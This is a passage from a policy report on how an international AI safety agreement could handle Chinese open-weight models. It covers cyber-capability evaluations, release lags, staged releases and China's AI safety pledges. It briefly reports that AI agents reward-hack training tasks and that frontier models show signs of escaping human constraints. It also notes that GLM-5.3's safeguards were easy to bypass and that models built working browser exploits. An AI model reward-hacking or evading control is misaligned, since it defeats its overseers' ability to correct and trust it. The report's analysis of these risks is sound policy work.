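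*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran in July, before the model's weights were public. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and records how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The best models achieved the most severe outcome, the ability to run any code on the target's machine, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

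The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. So the measured gap in ability is probably larger than the gap in what a criminal could get from each model. The evaluation also doesn't give the lag in months, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

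| Open model | What the test measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Hacking | "Significantly" behind, with no figure in months |

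The figures differ partly because they describe different models on different dates, and partly because the tasks vary in length. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on AISI's 70 short tasks than on long attacks, where a model has to follow a plan over many steps. The general pattern also has exceptions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier overall but only four months behind in hacking.

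*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, which would make open models look closer to closed models than they are. An agreement should probably rely on private tests, with a separate set for each danger it covers.

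### What a lag allows

Suppose signatories would reach some dangerous level of capability today and outsiders would reach it *L* months later. If the agreement delays signatories by *D* months, someone reaches that level after *D* or *L* months, whichever is shorter. The next table uses lags of 3 months, close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's, and 6 months, at the low end of the range for GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

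| Lag *L* | Delay *D* (invented) | Frontier held back by | Who leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 2 months | Signatories, by 1 month |
| 3 months | 9 months | 3 months | Outsiders, by 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 2 months | Signatories, by 4 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 6 months | Outsiders, by 3 months |

If *D* is less than *L*, the whole delay counts and signatories keep a lead of *L* − *D* months. If *D* is greater than *L*, the extra months bring the world no benefit and put outsiders ahead by *D* − *L* months. Outsiders may lose that lead if they publish their weights, because signatories can then download the model and learn from it.

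With open weights, the date when anyone can download a model at the dangerous level also matters. In this version of the calculation, that date stays at month *L* whatever signatories do. If signatories delay, defenders have less time to use the signatories' better models before attackers have something similar. With a lag of 6 months and a delay of 2 months, defenders get 4 months to prepare instead of 6.

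A pause in training could leave the world less prepared for hackers, even if it makes accidents at the signatories less likely. A pause in general release is better in this respect, because signatories can still give the model to selected defenders.

All this assumes that outsiders keep their old pace, but they learn from signatories and would probably slow down somewhat too. If a share *s* of the delay reaches them, they arrive after *L* + *sD* months, and signatories keep the lead as long as *D* is less than *L*/(1 − *s*).

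If *s* is one half, signatories can delay for up to twice the lag before they lose the lead. If the lag is 3 months, a nine-month delay holds the frontier back by 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 months instead of 3. If the lag is 6 months, outsiders arrive after 10.5 months, so the same delay holds the frontier back by the full nine months and signatories still lead by 1.5 months. The dangerous open model also arrives 4.5 months later in both cases.

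Nobody has measured *s*, and the evidence on it is mixed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, possibly because American models refuse to give the answers that would have taught it to hack. If so, non-signatories depend heavily on signatories in this area.

GLM-5.3 may have improved with little help from American models. According to Zhipu's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but more than doubles its results on tests of exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained it by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments. If this training accounts for the whole improvement, an American pause would not have prevented it. Zhipu also says that the hacking ability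 developed faster than it expected, so a drafter should not assume that today's lag behind American models will last.

### Whether a partial agreement is still worth having

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Risky Business News agreed with Western security agencies that it was no longer possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. The same reasoning counts against any agreement that leaves out open-weight developers, since signatories would accept the disadvantages of restraint while everyone could soon download an unrestricted model.

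But GLM-5.3's weights came out a little under five months after the announcement of Mythos, and by then defenders with access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. AISI likewise describes the lag as time to prepare. An agreement is also useful if it prevents signatories' own models from causing accidents, whatever non-signatories release.

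Software makers must also fix the flaws that are found, but publishing a fix before users receive it can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks let an attacker read files on a victim's computer once the victim opened a web page. A head start of several months therefore helps much less if software makers publish fixes long before users get them.

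Others think that open releases do more good than harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, repeats an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. Lambert expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of danger. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, there was little public sign of great harm. A wave of critical vulnerabilities then followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the claim but is now nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes ahead.

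Lambert argues more broadly that open models help to balance attack and defence. Baptista and Chen report a similar argument from Zhipu, that open-source programmers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies should not control them. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, because the company could investigate it properly only with an open model. Even AISI, which warns about open releases, says that some safety research requires access to a model's weights.

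These are good reasons to have open models, but weaker reasons to publish the most dangerous ones immediately. The case for openness is also much stronger for hacking than for biology, because a model that finds software flaws can help fix them, while a new pathogen has no equally quick fix. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

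Open weights also spread power less widely than free downloads might suggest. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Open releases therefore mostly help companies, universities and smaller governments, which gain some independence from the few developers of closed models. The hardware cost also keeps some criminals from running a large model themselves, but an attack on Firefox costs only $1,000, which will not deter many of them.

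### What a drafter can do

One option is to require safeguards against misuse only for models that are more dangerous than the best open model, since criminals can already use that one. The threshold must be set separately for each danger, because the best open model overall may not be the best at hacking. However, each more dangerous open release would weaken the agreement's requirements, giving non-signatories partial control over its terms. Duties that prevent accidents, such as not rewarding a model's written reasoning during training, should apply regardless of what open models can do.

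A drafter could also ask non-signatories for a staged release, in which a developer lets selected partners test a model before it publishes the weights. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3, announcing on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and would give selected security partners access in a controlled environment. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

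The two-week delay was a good precedent but a small sacrifice. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12 days after, so two weeks is hardly longer than a delay that already happens for other reasons. The safeguards also turned out to be easy to bypass. Staging is mainly useful because it gives defenders more time. Each month of staging adds a month to the lag *L* before the weights become public, so a three-month stage would double a three-month lag.

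Non-signatories have no duty to delay open-weight releases, but signatories could reward them for doing so. The ozone treaty let outsiders avoid its import bans if they complied with its limits, and an AI agreement could similarly exempt a developer from trade measures if it staged its releases. A developer might accept those terms even if it would never sign the agreement.

Governments in the agreement could also impose duties on hosts, the companies that store open models for download or run them for customers. Most users of a very large model need a host because they can't afford the hardware. A host that runs the model can do much of what a closed developer does, such as screening requests, watching for misuse and banning users. Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of the revenue that outside hosts earn from their models, so some hosts may soon have contracts with the developers.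 Developers could write safeguards into those contracts.

Duties on hosts would stop casual misuse better than serious attacks. An attacker can rent chips and load the weights privately, or use a host in a country outside the agreement. The cloud provider can check who the customer is, but it would have to inspect the customer's private work to know what the model was doing. Hosts would also need an exemption for security teams, or their filters would block investigations like Hugging Face's.

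The protection would not last long either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year. After that, someone who wants the capability may be able to run a model on their own computer without a host.

Preparing defences during the lag is the most dependable option against hacking because it does not require non-signatories to cooperate. An agreement could require signatories to give trusted defenders any model above a set hacking level before its general release, and to help pay for fixing the flaws they find. Software makers would also have to deliver fixes soon after publishing them. A few months is too short for most preparations against biological misuse, so staging and controlling the most dangerous releases matter more there.

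### What Beijing has done so far

The Chinese government could do more about open-weight releases than any of these clauses, because it can order Chinese developers to stop. It has not done so, and it has several reasons to favor open weights. Cheung and Wang explain that open weights let developers abroad improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of compute. Open weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the leading models. Chinese banks, government offices and the military can run the models offline, without depending on a foreign company that might cut them off.

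Chinese experts are nevertheless discussing limits. At a roundtable held in May 2026 by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with regulators.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would come under export controls.
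- Developers would in principle not open technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including those that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to the public.

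Reuters reported on 7 July that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak or steal AI technology. As of mid-August, tiered governance was not yet law. These discussions did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model so far, in November.

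Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against security. In a July speech, President Xi called for both open source and better measures against loss of control. Webster expects restrictions only when officials see a security risk that outweighs the benefits and that they cannot reduce in other ways. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model or a demonstration that AI can help create a new pathogen could change their minds.

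Chinese export controls on the most capable weights would remove much of the open-weight problem for an agreement, even if no Chinese company signed it, because the developers could no longer release those weights openly. Defenders in other countries would lose useful tools. The controls would also have to take effect before a model's release, since they could not recall weights already published.

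An American pause could make Beijing less likely to block a dangerous release in time. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American developers would probably encounter any new danger first, which may give Chinese officials time to act. But if a long pause let a Chinese developer take the lead, those officials would have to decide whether to let it publish the weights, without having seen what a similar model did elsewhere.

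## Bringing Chinese developers in

The Chinese government can order a Chinese company to hold back a model, but drafters abroad have no such power. If they want Chinese developers to join an agreement, they need terms that both the developers and their government would accept. Most leading Chinese developers have already signed a domestic safety pledge, which gives some idea of what those terms might be.

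### Seventeen companies and a ministry

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched the commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank belonging to the same ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat.

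The companies volunteered, but under state observation. Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020, including an earlier pledge, laid the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might reasonably treat the new pledge as early notice of a law.

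The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists its signatories by their registered names, so DeepSeek appears as Beijing DeepQuest and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu. Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, 01.AI, Ant, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and the security company 360 also signed, as did China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. ByteDance signed only through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, so the commitments may not cover the teams that train its models. Several of the seventeen signatories are far from the frontier, and a drafter should not count them toward a threshold.

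Moonshot, which makes the strongest open-weight model, is missing from both the alliance's seventeen signatories and METR's list of twenty Seoul signatories. It is the only one of the twelve developers in this report's opening table on neither list. The alliance called the seventeen the "first" signatories, so others may have joined since, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) still gave the number as 17 the following summer. There is no clear sign that Moonshot has signed anything. Not signing does not make it indifferent to safety. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* carried an item about Moonshot's model headed "Kimi curbs cyber offense".

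### Six promises, and no promise to stop

The next table sets each of the six Chinese commitments beside the nearest promise in the Seoul text.

| Chinese commitment | Nearest Seoul promise |
|---|---|
| 1. Appoint a leader and a specialised team for safety, define "realistic safety risk baselines", manage risks throughout a model's life, and take suitable precautions with open-source projects | Assign roles and resources, and set the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable; nothing specific on open source |
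| 2. Have experts attack each model to find its weaknesses before a release or update, and test its reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| 3. Protect training data from tampering, and encrypt users' data | None |
| 4. Monitor the hardware and software that run the models, simulate attacks on them, and prepare for emergencies | Protect unreleased models against theft |
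| 5. Disclose safety measures, and describe each model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework, and explain what part outsiders play in it |
| 6. Research the risks of AI agents and robots, and share the findings | Research the risks that AI poses to society |

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the wording is identical. The biggest gap is in the first row. The Chinese text refers to a "baseline", which sounds like a risk threshold, but does not define which risks it covers or what a company must do when a model crosses it. None of the six commitments requires a company to delay a release, withdraw a model or, as the Seoul text does, halt development when the risk is too high.

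The second commitment is also weaker than it appears, because it prioritizes a model's general reasoning and its performance in ordinary industries and does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company could largely satisfy it by checking that a medical chatbot gives sound advice. The sixth commitment mentions "uncontrollable elements" in agents, but only as a subject for research.

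Singer attributes the missing red lines to economic concerns. After its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, and red lines could have looked too restrictive.

The gap has mattered less in practice than on paper. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax signed both pledges, but METR found that none of them published a Seoul framework. A company that promises to stop at a threshold without specifying it has promised very little more than DeepSeek or Alibaba has.

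### What the companies did afterwards

CAICT followed up within three months, asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as examples. After Seoul, by contrast, mostly outsiders such as METR tracked what each company had published.

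In July 2025 DeepSeek and other large signatories disclosed how they had carried out the commitments. CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government-affiliated think tank published a follow-up text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site. The new text added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks.

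Sources disagree about what this second text was. AI Frontiers described it as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent". Critics of that account say the text was the alliance's plan for future work, so no company would have signed it yet. The report in Secrss fits the critics' version better, since it names research institutions as the publishers and describes disclosure and testing with the existing signatories as the next step. Either way, DeepSeek signed the December 2024 commitments, and nobody seems to claim that it has withdrawn. To avoid similar confusion, drafters should state whether a signature on the first version carries over to a revised one.

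There is little evidence that the companies keep their promises, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Concordia AI's October briefs covered a new safety department at ByteDance, which would fit the first commitment, although it came almost two years after the signing. They also covered DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in a training task instead of doing the task. Readable reasoning notes are useful against a similar problem.

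Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Because these are trends in models, they reveal little about whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, though they do suggest that it hasn't been enough.

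The Chinese commitments require little. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, for example, arguably satisfied them in full, even though the model's safeguards were easy to bypass.

### Whether the Chinese pledge could count toward a threshold

A foreign pledge should count toward an agreement's threshold only if the developers who signed the pledge have the same duty, produce the same evidence and face the same kind of outside check as the agreement's own signatories.

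| Duty in the new agreement | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Yes | Yes |
| Stop if the risk is too high | No | Yes, at a level each company chooses |
| Leave reasoning notes unrewarded | No | No |

Judged by the duties it imposes, the Chinese pledge could count toward an agreement about testing, though the drafter would have to specify tests for the serious dangers. It could not count toward the specimen clause, but neither could the Seoul commitments or the White House accord, so an American drafter who rejects the Chinese pledge for this reason would have to reject those too.

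Neither pledge requires a company to show an outsider how it rewards its models during training. There are some shared testing methods, though. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute. If both sides use the same software, each can rerun the other's tests and compare the results.

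The Chinese pledge might do better than Seoul's on outside checks, since Seoul's has none. CAICT said in 2025 that it would put the follow-up text into practice through disclosure and testing with the signatories. CAICT answers to a ministry, so it doesn't depend on the companies, and they have good reason to cooperate with it. But foreign competitors would have to trust a Chinese government body's word about Chinese companies. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is not an obvious alternative because, as of 2025, it was a network of existing institutions with no dedicated staff or budget.

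The invented example shows how counting a pledge that shouldn't count can hurt the developers who signed the agreement. Suppose the threshold is seven, four developers have signed, and the registrar also counts three members of a foreign pledge, so the agreement takes effect. If those three do not adopt the practice, the four signatories get 4 − 3.5 − 3 = −2.5 each.

If the three adopt a share *f* of the practice, each of them adds *f* to everyone's safety and takes 0.5*f* less business from each of the four. Each of the four then gets −2.5 + 4.5*f*, which is above zero when *f* is more than about 0.56. So in this example the foreign pledge does not have to match the agreement, but it has to deliver more than half of the practice, and today's Chinese pledge would deliver none of it.

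### Two agreements that count each other's members

A second agreement in China with the same duty would make the tests easier to pass. Under mutual recognition, each side keeps its own text and inspectors and counts the other side's members toward its threshold.

This suits how China usually adopts foreign ideas. Singer observes that Beijing often launches a domestic version in its own political language before it joins the international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit. An idea with Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home, so Chinese companies might accept a duty from their own alliance that they would refuse from a Californian pledge.

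Separate agreements also reduce the antitrust risk, because they need fewer meetings between companies, and they help with export controls. The United States put the Beijing Academy of AI, a founding member of the Chinese safety association, on its Entity List in March 2025. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage technical exchanges because its boundaries are unclear.

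Recognition could take the form of an extra line in the specimen clause, also invented:

> 8. The registrar counts developers bound by another agreement toward line 4 if that agreement imposes the same duty, its inspectors have the access described in line 3, and both registrars have tested the same models with similar results. The registrar may stop counting them on 30 days' notice.

The drafters also have to avoid a deadlock in which each agreement can enter into force only after the other has. Both texts should make entry into force depend on the combined number of signatures, which the two registrars can count before any duty begins.

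The main weakness is that each side inspects its own companies and may be too lenient with them. Testing the same models would expose a careless laboratory, but it would not reveal what happened inside a training run. To find that out, each side would have to let the other's inspectors observe some of its inspections, and neither government has shown much interest in this. Two texts can also diverge over time. A single agreement would avoid some of these problems, but there may be none that both governments would let their companies sign.

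### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China and the United States would set up an official dialogue on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) described this as the end of a two-year freeze. The previous talks, in Geneva in 2024, had achieved little. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

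The new dialogue held its first session in September, within a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another AI dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

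Each government announced the result in its own statement, a very small example of two parallel texts serving in place of a joint one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would help a drafter more than the incident channel would, because the two sides need comparable tests before they can recognise each other's pledges. By 17 November, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would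 follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but mentions no military agreement (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong, 2026). On the same day, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026), and the new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect.

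None of this requires a developer to give anything up. Like the test ban's monitoring stations, the incident channel can be useful before any harder duties begin. The registrars of two parallel agreements could also use it to notify each other. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What China wants in return

Chinese officials say they want cooperation. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, warned against unchecked competition in AI and said a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He also said the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI and that the technology should not become a "game for the rich".

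The second part of that message now has an institution behind it. Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where Beijing was expected to pitch an alternative model for global AI development, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The main development was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes. China could offer this organization as the home for an agreement, but the United States would almost certainly refuse. Mutual recognition would let each side keep its preferred forum.

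China also objects to chip controls. Kimmel reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. An account of the May summit from Fudan University in Shanghai helps explain the suspicion. During the meeting, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese labs could exploit loopholes in export controls to narrow the gap with American models. Observers in Shanghai must find it hard to separate the company's concern for safety from its interest in staying ahead.

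The Asia Society's report also raises the argument that chip restrictions make Chinese models less safe because they leave labs with less compute for testing. This is probably partly right, but each lab decides how to divide its compute, and one with more chips might use them all to train a larger model.

The obvious bargain is "chips for safety", in which the United States eases export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments, but this may appeal less to China than it once did. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, as it tries to build its own supply. The United States could offer better chips, but these would speed up the Chinese developers it wants to slow down.

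It is harder to judge whether Beijing worries about the same dangers. The Asia Society's report concluded that Chinese regulators cared mainly about politically sensitive content. It predicted that proposals about loss of control would fail and that joint work against hackers and makers of biological or chemical weapons would have better prospects. If the report is right, the specimen clause has poor prospects in China, because it is mostly about loss of control.

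In September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had since flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. The national cybersecurity standards committee had also produced a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is guidance, and earlier versions identified dangers better than they addressed them. The second version warned that open-source models could help criminals train malicious ones, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) found its proposed remedy unsatisfying. The same committee's 2025 plan for technical standards included a guide to building safeguards against loss of control. If that guide became a binding standard, a drafter could ask for it to include the reasoning-notes practice.

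In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*. Individual Chinese experts had been saying similar things for years, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes a warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction. The Qiushi essay is not a policy, but officials can now raise the subject without taking a risky position.

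### Whether to start without China

Some people would make China's participation a condition of an agreement. MIRI's proposed treaty begins with a coalition led by the United States and China. Singer argued in 2025 that the Seoul commitments would have limited use without China, one of the two countries that matter most. The Carnegie Endowment adds that Chinese models will soon pose risks comparable to American ones, and that anyone can misuse a model to cause harm anywhere, wherever it was developed.

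Others would go ahead without China, at least at first. Amodei's plan puts coordination among democracies before any global agreement. Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" on export controls to change Beijing's calculations.

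McGuire may be right about Beijing's current intentions, since the Geneva talks went much as we would expect if he is. But the current chip controls give Beijing no reason to adopt a safety practice, because adopting one would not end the controls.

The invented example can help determine when an agreement needs China. Suppose three of the ten developers are Chinese and the Chinese government decides for all three. The other seven can start without them or wait.

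| What the practice prevents (invented example) | Each of the seven gets by starting alone | Each Chinese developer then gets outside | Each of the ten gets if all join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents of limited size | 2.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| A disaster that each outsider has a 10% chance of causing | 0.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| A disaster that each outsider has a 50% chance of causing | −3.8 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

For limited accidents, the seven gain by starting alone, so a clause that makes them wait for China would not be believable. In the 50 percent case, they lose 3.8 each by starting alone, so they would wait. Beijing then gets 6.5 for each of its developers if it joins and nothing if it doesn't, so it joins. In the 10 percent case, the seven can start alone, and Beijing still does better by joining.

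The first row also shows why it is better to negotiate with Beijing than with the companies. If seven others have joined, a Chinese company deciding alone gets 3.5 by joining and 7 by staying out, so it would need an inducement worth 3.5. If Beijing brings in all three Chinese companies together, they give up only 0.5 each. The seven would gain 4.5 each, or 31.5 in total, and could easily compensate the three for their combined loss of 1.5.

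These numbers somewhat overstate the deal's appeal. If the Chinese developers also pick up the business that the seven lose, they get 10.5 each by staying out in the first row, the inducement rises to 4 each, and they would stay out in the 10 percent case too. The calculation also assumes that Beijing rates the danger as highly as the other seven do. A government that thinks a disaster is unlikely sees itself in the first row and waits for a better offer, so what Qiushi publishes matters to drafters.

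A condition that names China also gives it a veto, like the one Russia had over Kyoto, and China would probably ask for chips in return for joining. Drafters can limit this leverage by attaching the condition only to duties that are pointless without China. Inspections, incident reports, the rule on reasoning notes and any pause shorter than Moonshot's lag could start with seven developers from any country. Only a longer pause would have to wait until both registrars had certified that it also bound the Chinese developers.
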